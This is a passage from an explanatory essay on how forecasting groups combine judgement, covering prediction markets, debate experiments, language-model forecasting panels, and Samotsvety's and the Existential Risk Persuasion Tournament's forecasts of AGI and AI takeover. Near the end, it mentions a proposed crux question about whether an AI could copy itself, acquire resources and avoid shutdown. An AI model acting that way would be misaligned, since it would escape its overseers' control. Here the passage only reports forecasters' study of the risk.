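A better-designed market closed most of the gap with the teams. In the project's fourth year, traders bought from and sold to an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price, which helps when few people are trading. Atanasov and colleagues compared this market with the teams on 136 questions. Ordinary teams scored 0.203 against the market's 0.215 (lower is better), and elite teams scored 0.156 against 0.173 for a market of elite forecasters. Overall, teams led by 0.015 with a standard error of 0.010, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

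The choice of people mattered more than the choice of system. Elite crowds scored about 21% better than ordinary ones, even though the ordinary crowds were three times as large. A plain average of the elite teams' forecasts beat the full algorithm applied to the ordinary teams by 15%. (The project did not randomly assign the elite forecasters, many of whom chose between the teams and the market or stayed with the system they knew.)

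At least part of the project's most famous result, a lead of about 30% over US intelligence analysts, also came from the algorithm used to combine forecasts. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities and Misha_Yagudin, 2022), a post by two researchers at the consultancy Arb, notes that the 30% figure compares the project's best aggregate with a market in which the analysts traded. When the project's own forecasters used a market, they did about as well as the analysts.

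There is some evidence that superforecasters can be more accurate than a real-money market. Good Judgment's *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim* compared them with the betting site Polymarket on interest rate decisions by four central banks. The superforecasters' average score was 0.135 and Polymarket's was 0.159, where lower is better. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has an interest in the result. The comparison used 1,756 daily forecasts, but many of them concerned the same few decisions, so the test is much smaller than it sounds.

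### Several groups that debate separately

If people make the same mistakes as their team-mates but different ones from other teams, averaging across teams should recover much of the accuracy that the average loses through discussion. The 12 team-mates from the earlier example could instead be divided into three teams of four, with v still at 0.6. If the error correlation is 0.5 within teams and 0.1 between them, the variance of the overall average falls from 0.325 to 0.165, slightly better than the 0.175 for the independents.

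Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds*, tested this arrangement on an audience of 5,180 people. Everyone first answered eight general-knowledge questions alone, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. They then formed groups of five and had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of the eight. Finally, they answered all eight alone again.

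The average of four groups' agreed answers had 49% less error than the average of 1,400 people's initial answers. The agreed answers of only one or two groups were no more accurate than the initial answers of the five or ten people in them, so the benefit depended on having several groups. A second chance to answer does not explain the improvement, because averages improved by less than 3% when people answered again without having discussed the question.

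Discussion made the answers within each group more alike but made the groups differ more from each other. Navajas and colleagues tested how much this mattered by averaging the final answers of people from different groups. These averages had 26% less error than averages of the same number of people from a single group. The groups' agreed answers were also less biased than the average of their members' first answers. This helps explain how four groups could beat 1,400 individuals, since averaging even a very large number of answers does not remove a bias they share.

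When Navajas and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 people in a laboratory, participants rated sharing arguments as the biggest contributor to their agreement, at an average of 7.7 out of 10. Simple rules such as taking the median or following the most confident person could not reproduce the accuracy of the original groups.

The main weakness is that the groups discussed only four questions. The large number of people makes the result precise for those four, but gives little information about how it would vary across others. The questions also had answers that someone in the group might partly know. Forecasting groups may gain less from a minute's conversation, because nobody in them knows the answer to a question such as whether a government will fall next year.

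### Panels of language models

Language models let researchers control what each member of a group reads and hears, which is very hard to do with people. In two recent experiments, panels of three models made forecasts, exchanged views and then forecast again.

*The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025) tested panels of three AI models. Some panels contained GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini Pro 2.5, and others contained three copies of one model. In some panels every member got the same background information, and in others each got a different part. After the first round, the models saw each other's probabilities and reasons and forecast again. Schneider and Schramm compared the panels' median forecasts before and after this exchange on 202 questions, using log loss, a score based on the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, where lower is better.

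| Panel | Before | After | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models, same information | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Different models, divided information | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Same model, same information | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
| Same model, divided information | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

Mixed panels improved by about 4%, and panels of identical models did not improve. The one significant result would not remain significant after a standard correction for four comparisons, which requires a p-value below 0.0125. The experiment also could not test whether models benefit from pooling evidence. The background information did not significantly improve their first forecasts, so they had little to gain from sharing it.

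Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, used three copies of the same small model, GPT-5.4 mini, and varied what they read. The test had 250 questions from Polymarket, with up to 20 documents for each. In the divided arrangement, all three copies read the most relevant half of the documents, and each also got a separate share of the rest. They exchanged arguments and the documents behind them, but kept their probabilities private. Li and colleagues score forecasts from 0 to 1, so the Brier scores here are double theirs:

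| What members read | What they exchanged | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Partly different documents | Arguments and documents | 0.329 |
| Partly different documents | Only numbers | 0.337 |
| Partly different documents | Nothing | 0.340 |
| The same documents | Arguments and numbers | 0.363 |
| The same documents | Arguments without numbers | 0.330 |

When the members read the same documents and saw each other's numbers, one round of discussion removed about three quarters of their disagreement. Their errors became almost perfectly correlated (r close to 1 in the variance formula), so averaging three forecasts was hardly better than using one. Members who had read different documents scored better even without talking. Discussion improved their score by 3%, which was not statistically significant.

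Li and colleagues conclude that differences in evidence drive the improvement. The last row complicates this, because hiding the numbers did almost as much good as dividing the documents. But on a second set of 231 questions, hiding the numbers barely helped, lowering the score from 0.487 to 0.485, while dividing the documents lowered it to 0.442. Dividing the documents therefore has better support, and the value of hiding the numbers seems to depend on the questions.

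These panels also needed the opposite of extremizing. The models were overconfident that events would happen, so Li and colleagues pulled the averages towards 30%. An average of 70% became 50%, whereas the project's Year 1 method would have made it at least 93%. The adjustment improved scores on both sets of questions, including the second, which they had not used to choose it. An extremizing value that works for one group of forecasters can therefore be badly wrong for another.

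The danger is probably smaller for human teams than for these panels, because people bring different knowledge to a discussion even when they have read the same article, and they look for their own sources. But a team whose members have similar backgrounds and follow the same few writers has some of the same problem as three copies of a model.

### One team, several teams or independent forecasters

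A single team makes the most sense when there are too few good forecasters to form several, and when each knows something the others don't. Discussion is then the best way to bring the evidence together. Members should forecast both before and after the discussion, as in the IDEA protocol. Whoever combines the final forecasts should extremize them little, if at all, unless past results show that the team is underconfident.

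If there are enough people for three or more teams, it is probably better to keep the teams apart until they have made their forecasts and then average across them. Members still benefit from criticism, and a mistake that spreads through one team affects only part of the aggregate. The Good Judgment Project's own aggregates had this structure, so its results support using several teams more directly than using one.

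Independent forecasters are a better choice than a team when there are many of them and discussion would mostly repeat what everyone has already read. They are also safer when the available people share a strong opinion that discussion would reinforce. Their average may need more extremizing than a team's if they hold different evidence.

None of these experiments compared one large team, several small teams and a group of independents with the same total number of human forecasters in each arrangement, so the case for several teams is partly inferred. An organisation could test it by scoring the combined forecast from each arrangement on the same questions. It is harder to measure directly how correlated forecasters' errors are, because a surprising event makes everyone look wrong in the same direction, even people who reasoned well and never spoke to each other.

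## Groups that forecast AI: Samotsvety and the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Samotsvety is a single team of strong forecasters who read and discuss the same material and then combine their forecasts. In 2022 and 2023 it published forecasts about advanced AI. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put similar questions to many more people, in many teams, and its typical superforecaster was far less worried than Samotsvety. Nobody can score the longest-range forecasts for decades, so for now the best evidence about them is how each group worked and how well it did on questions that have closed.

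### How Samotsvety built its record

Misha Yagudin, Nuño Sempere and Eli Lifland started Samotsvety as a team on CSET-Foretell, a public forecasting site that later became INFER. Samotsvety explains alongside its AI forecasts that they then invited people with strong forecasting records and sensible comments, mostly from Good Judgment Open, another public site. A few members are also superforecasters. Some people joined through social connections, which tilted the group towards effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and has long worried about AI.

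Samotsvety came first on the site in 2020, with a relative score of −0.912 against −0.062 for the runner-up, according to its track-record page. It won again in 2021 with −3.259, against −0.889 for the next team and −0.267 for the site's professional forecasters. A relative score compares a forecaster's Brier score with those of other forecasters, and lower is better. Two Brier scores can differ by at most 2 on one question, so −3.259 must be a total over several questions. A team could therefore extend its lead by answering more questions as well as by answering them better.

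Twelve members also list their scores on Good Judgment Open, which are 18% to 37% better than the median. Samotsvety recruited many of its members because they had done well there, so some of that lead is probably luck. Winning two seasons in a row on another site is better evidence of skill. But Samotsvety had no control group, so its record cannot show whether its members forecast better together than they would have alone.

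### The 2022 forecasts of AI risk

Over a few weekly meetings, members discussed each section of *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Most had read it, though some had only skimmed it or watched a presentation. About five had some expertise in AI. In September 2022 Lifland surveyed the members, dropped the highest and lowest forecasts on each question, and took the geometric mean of the remaining odds.

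Lifland published only the forecasts made after the discussions and does not mention collecting any beforehand, so we cannot tell how much the discussions changed people's forecasts. Almost everyone seemed to give at least a 5% chance that power-seeking AI would disempower humanity by 2070, though Lifland had expected a lot of scepticism about the report.

| Question | All 11 members | The 5 not highly engaged in effective altruism before joining | Range |
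|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takeover by 2100 | 25% | 14% | 3% to 91.5% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 38% | 23% | 4% to 98% |
| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 26% | 10% to 70% |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 77% | 45% to 80% |

The takeover question was conditional on no other catastrophe happening before sufficiently advanced AI existed. AGI meant, roughly, AI that could cheaply replace all human labour or that transformed the world just as much.

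The meetings did not produce a consensus about risk. The odds implied by the highest forecast of a takeover were about 350 times those implied by the lowest. This spread is some evidence against groupthink, but it also means the 25% depends heavily on who took part. The 14% is even less stable. If Lifland trimmed it in the same way, it is based on three people's forecasts.

### Eight forecasts of AGI by 2030

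Samotsvety met again on 21 January 2023, after the research group Epoch AI asked for an update. *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines* (Yagudin, Mann and Sempere, 2023) gives forecasts from eight members and uses a different definition of AGI. Under this definition, AGI arrives when someone develops a system that can pass an adversarial Turing test against a person who answers knowledge questions better than 95% of the population and can consult experts. In such a test, the judges try hard to unmask the AI, and the human participants try hard to prove that they are human. The AI passes if at least half of the judges rate it as more human than at least a third of the human participants.

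The eight forecasts of AGI by 2030 were 20%, 23%, 26%, 28%, 33%, 35%, 39% and 40%. To find their geometric mean of odds, first turn each probability p into odds, p / (1 − p):

0.250, 0.299, 0.351, 0.389, 0.493, 0.538, 0.639, 0.667

The natural logarithms of these odds average −0.846. Converting back gives odds of e^(−0.846) = 0.429, and a probability of 0.429 / 1.429, or 30%. The ordinary mean is 30.5%, so the choice of average hardly matters here.

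Extremizing changes the forecast much more. With a = 3, as in the Good Judgment Project's first year, the odds become 0.429³ = 0.079, and the forecast falls to about 7%. With a = 1.32, the value the project used for elite teams in its fourth year, the forecast is 25%. A forecast of 7% would make sense only if the members had started from 50% and found largely separate reasons for doubt, but these eight had mostly read the same report and discussed it together.

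If Samotsvety's members had started well below 50% and relied on separate evidence, their combined forecast should instead have been higher than their average. For example, two people who each moved from 10% to 30% on independent evidence should reach 62% when they combine it. By leaving the average at 30%, Samotsvety in effect assumed that its members shared nearly all their evidence. This is plausible, but nobody has measured how much evidence they shared.

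Yagudin and colleagues also give a "95% CI" of 16% to 45%. They calculated it as the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations of the eight forecasts, so it measures how much the members differed, not how uncertain they were about when AGI would arrive. If all eight had said 30%, the interval would have been a single point.

Epoch AI's staff trusted this forecast more than four others that relied on judgement, and gave it 40% of the total weight. Epoch AI fitted a smooth curve to each member's answers and combined the curves, which gave a 28% chance of AGI by 2030.

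### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that includes Tetlock, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology and other risks. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on it, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023).

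The tournament had four stages. It collected forecasts before any discussion, which Samotsvety is not known to have done. Participants then joined teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, and the two groups also debated each other. The Institute gave prizes for written reasoning that helped other people forecast better.

Paying people for accurate forecasts about 2100 is harder. Hadshar (2023) explains in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that the Institute used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other participants will forecast. This measures how well someone understands other people's opinions, which may be wrong. Superforecasters outperformed experts on this measure, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Hadshar notes in a companion post that this may be because they are a small community who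 often discuss forecasts with each other.

These were the median forecasts for AI by 2100:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI reduces the population to below 5,000 | 0.38% | 3% |

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially moved the other in four months of discussion. The superforecasters did move closer to one another. The standard deviation of their median dates for advanced AI fell by 38%, while that of the AI experts rose by 35%. But only nine AI experts answered that question, so one or two of them could have caused the rise.

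Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that supports their existing views when events are unlikely to embarrass them. People who were very worried about AI gave extreme forecasts at long range but not at short range. They also overestimated how worried others were.

Some participants blamed the format. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one described a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, with hastily written notes and waits of more than a week for feedback. Another doubted that comment threads suited such complicated subjects and had wanted to set up calls. But the Good Judgment Project's teams also used usernames and wrote at different times, and they did well. One difference is that their questions closed within months, so members soon learned whose judgement to trust. This fits Karger and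 colleagues' explanation, which no experiment has tested directly.

The experts were also an unusual sample. About 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

### Comparing the two groups

Samotsvety and the superforecasters were answering different questions when they gave 25% and 0.38%. An AI takeover might not kill most people, and AI could kill a tenth of humanity without taking over.

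A survey after the XPT allows a closer comparison because it used the same definition of AGI as Samotsvety's 2022 forecasts. Assuming AGI arrived by 2070, the median superforecaster gave a 1% chance of human extinction by 2100 and 3% by 2200. AI experts gave 6% and 7%. Samotsvety gave 38%, and its lowest forecast was 4%. But its question had no end date and covered existential catastrophe, which also includes outcomes where people survive but humanity permanently loses its potential. Both differences should raise Samotsvety's number, though probably not enough to explain such a large gap.

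They also disagreed about when AGI would arrive. Under that shared definition, the superforecasters gave it a 13% chance of arriving by 2070, while Samotsvety gave it a 32% chance within 20 years.

The gap for 2030 is larger, but the comparison is less fair. Hadshar lists the XPT superforecasters' 1% next to Samotsvety's 31% (the ordinary mean, rounded up). The 1% was the chance that Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, would affirm that AGI existed. The superforecasters also made their forecasts a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Samotsvety nearly two months after.

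The superforecasters' answers depended heavily on wording. They gave a 21% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists, but in a later survey they gave only a 13% chance of AGI itself by 2070. Far fewer people answered the Bostrom question, but those who took the later survey had given it the same 21%. Differences of a few percentage points between groups therefore mean little.

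Estimates of very small probabilities may be even less reliable. When the Institute asked members of the public for the odds of extinction instead of a percentage, their estimates were about a million times lower. It did not test whether superforecasters' estimates shift in the same way.

### Eight weeks of argument

The Institute tried again to settle the disagreement in April and May 2023, in a project described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. It brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant spent 31.

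The sceptics' median forecast of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's fell from 25% to 20%, but not necessarily because of the debate. Three of the six people who lowered their forecasts said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain the result. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. Discussion helps most when someone knows a fact that the others don't, but here both sides had much the same facts and disagreed about what followed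 from them.

The participants also looked for questions whose answers would bring their views closer together. One of the best was whether METR, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues estimated that the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

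Part of the dispute was about timing. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, not far below the worried group's 40%. The Institute had chosen people who disagreed strongly, so this was a harder test of discussion than most teams face.

### What has happened since

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

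| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

A forecast of 2.3% for an event that happens has a Brier score of 1.91, close to the worst possible. Both groups underestimated AI progress on all four questions, the superforecasters by more. Averaging their forecasts could not correct this error because most superforecasters shared it. It is unclear whether discussion spread the error or they arrived with it.

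The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but individuals did no better than simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend.

Faster AI progress fits Samotsvety's view of AGI better than the superforecasters', but it is much weaker evidence about the danger. The Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-range accuracy and their beliefs about long-term risks.

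Samotsvety's forecast for 2030 can't be scored yet. Six of its eight members gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2025 or 2026, so its absence at the end of 2026 would be only weak evidence against their forecasts. The XPT's next large set of questions closes in 2030. It includes the question about Bostrom, to which AI experts gave a 9% probability and superforecasters 1%.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the Institute's newer project, LEAP, which surveys experts, superforecasters and the public every month. Its experts come from a wider range of backgrounds. The 277 who answered LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) included 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. By September 2026 the panel's experts saw a 0.3% chance of a catastrophe related to AI before the end of 2030 and a 2% chance of one by 2050, according to the Institute's *Automating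 Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The XPT's AI experts had put the chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity by those years at 0.35% and 5%. The lower figure for 2050 does not show that experts have become less worried, because the two projects recruited different people.

### Objections to Samotsvety's forecasts

*Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, objects that Samotsvety's members were more likely than other forecasters to be interested in AI and to think it important. Yagudin and colleagues raise a similar concern, that members who care about AI may have been more likely to join the exercise. They reply that nearly the same people took part in 2022 and 2023. This suggests that a change in who took part did not cause the rise in the group's forecasts, but members who care about AI could have been more likely to volunteer both times.

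Lifland responded by calculating a separate aggregate for the five members who had not been highly engaged in effective altruism. Their aggregate probability of an AI takeover was 14%, which suggests that a background in effective altruism accounts for some of the group's worry. But several members became more involved in the movement after joining Samotsvety, and most had read the same report, so the 14% is not an outside opinion.

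Reading Carlsmith's report may also have given members the same blind spots, though they did not simply copy its conclusion. Their estimates differed from Carlsmith's, which was a 5% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070. Yagudin and colleagues say that by January 2023 the group had considered how much to worry that it was hearing a biased selection of arguments. Its forecasts of AGI still rose, because members were relying less on historical base rates and more on year-by-year thinking about AI progress, and had spent a lot of time using the latest systems. These are reasonable grounds for changing a forecast, but the whole group shared them.

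The definition of AGI caused another dispute. A commenter pointed out that judges might still be able to identify an AI long after it had transformed the economy. Yagudin replied that members had followed the spirit of the definition instead of its exact wording. That avoids such edge cases, but it will make the forecasts harder to score.

The most serious objection is that Samotsvety earned its record mainly on questions about geopolitics and technology that closed within 12 months, as Yagudin and colleagues acknowledge. A reader asked for one-year forecasts about AI, which would have been a more relevant test. Yagudin had recorded some expectations about the next generation of language models but did not plan to post them on the forum. Lifland ranked Samotsvety's aggregate above one from superforecasters, while admitting to bias, but below the forecasts of a few individuals with good judgement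 who had thought about AI risk for much longer, which implies that a short-range record is not enough.

The group's more recent work is somewhat easier to test. In October 2024, seven members estimated the chances that various catastrophes would kill more than a million people in any one year of the next ten, according to Samotsvety's list of posts. The forecasts were meant to inform Sentinel, a project that tries to prevent or limit emerging catastrophes. For the AI 2027 project, Lifland helped produce a forecast that gave roughly a 25% chance that superhuman AI coders would arrive in 2027.

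Forecasts made by AI systems raise the same problem. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that these systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional forecasting questions, and that researchers still need to learn how quickly their performance drops on other kinds of questions.
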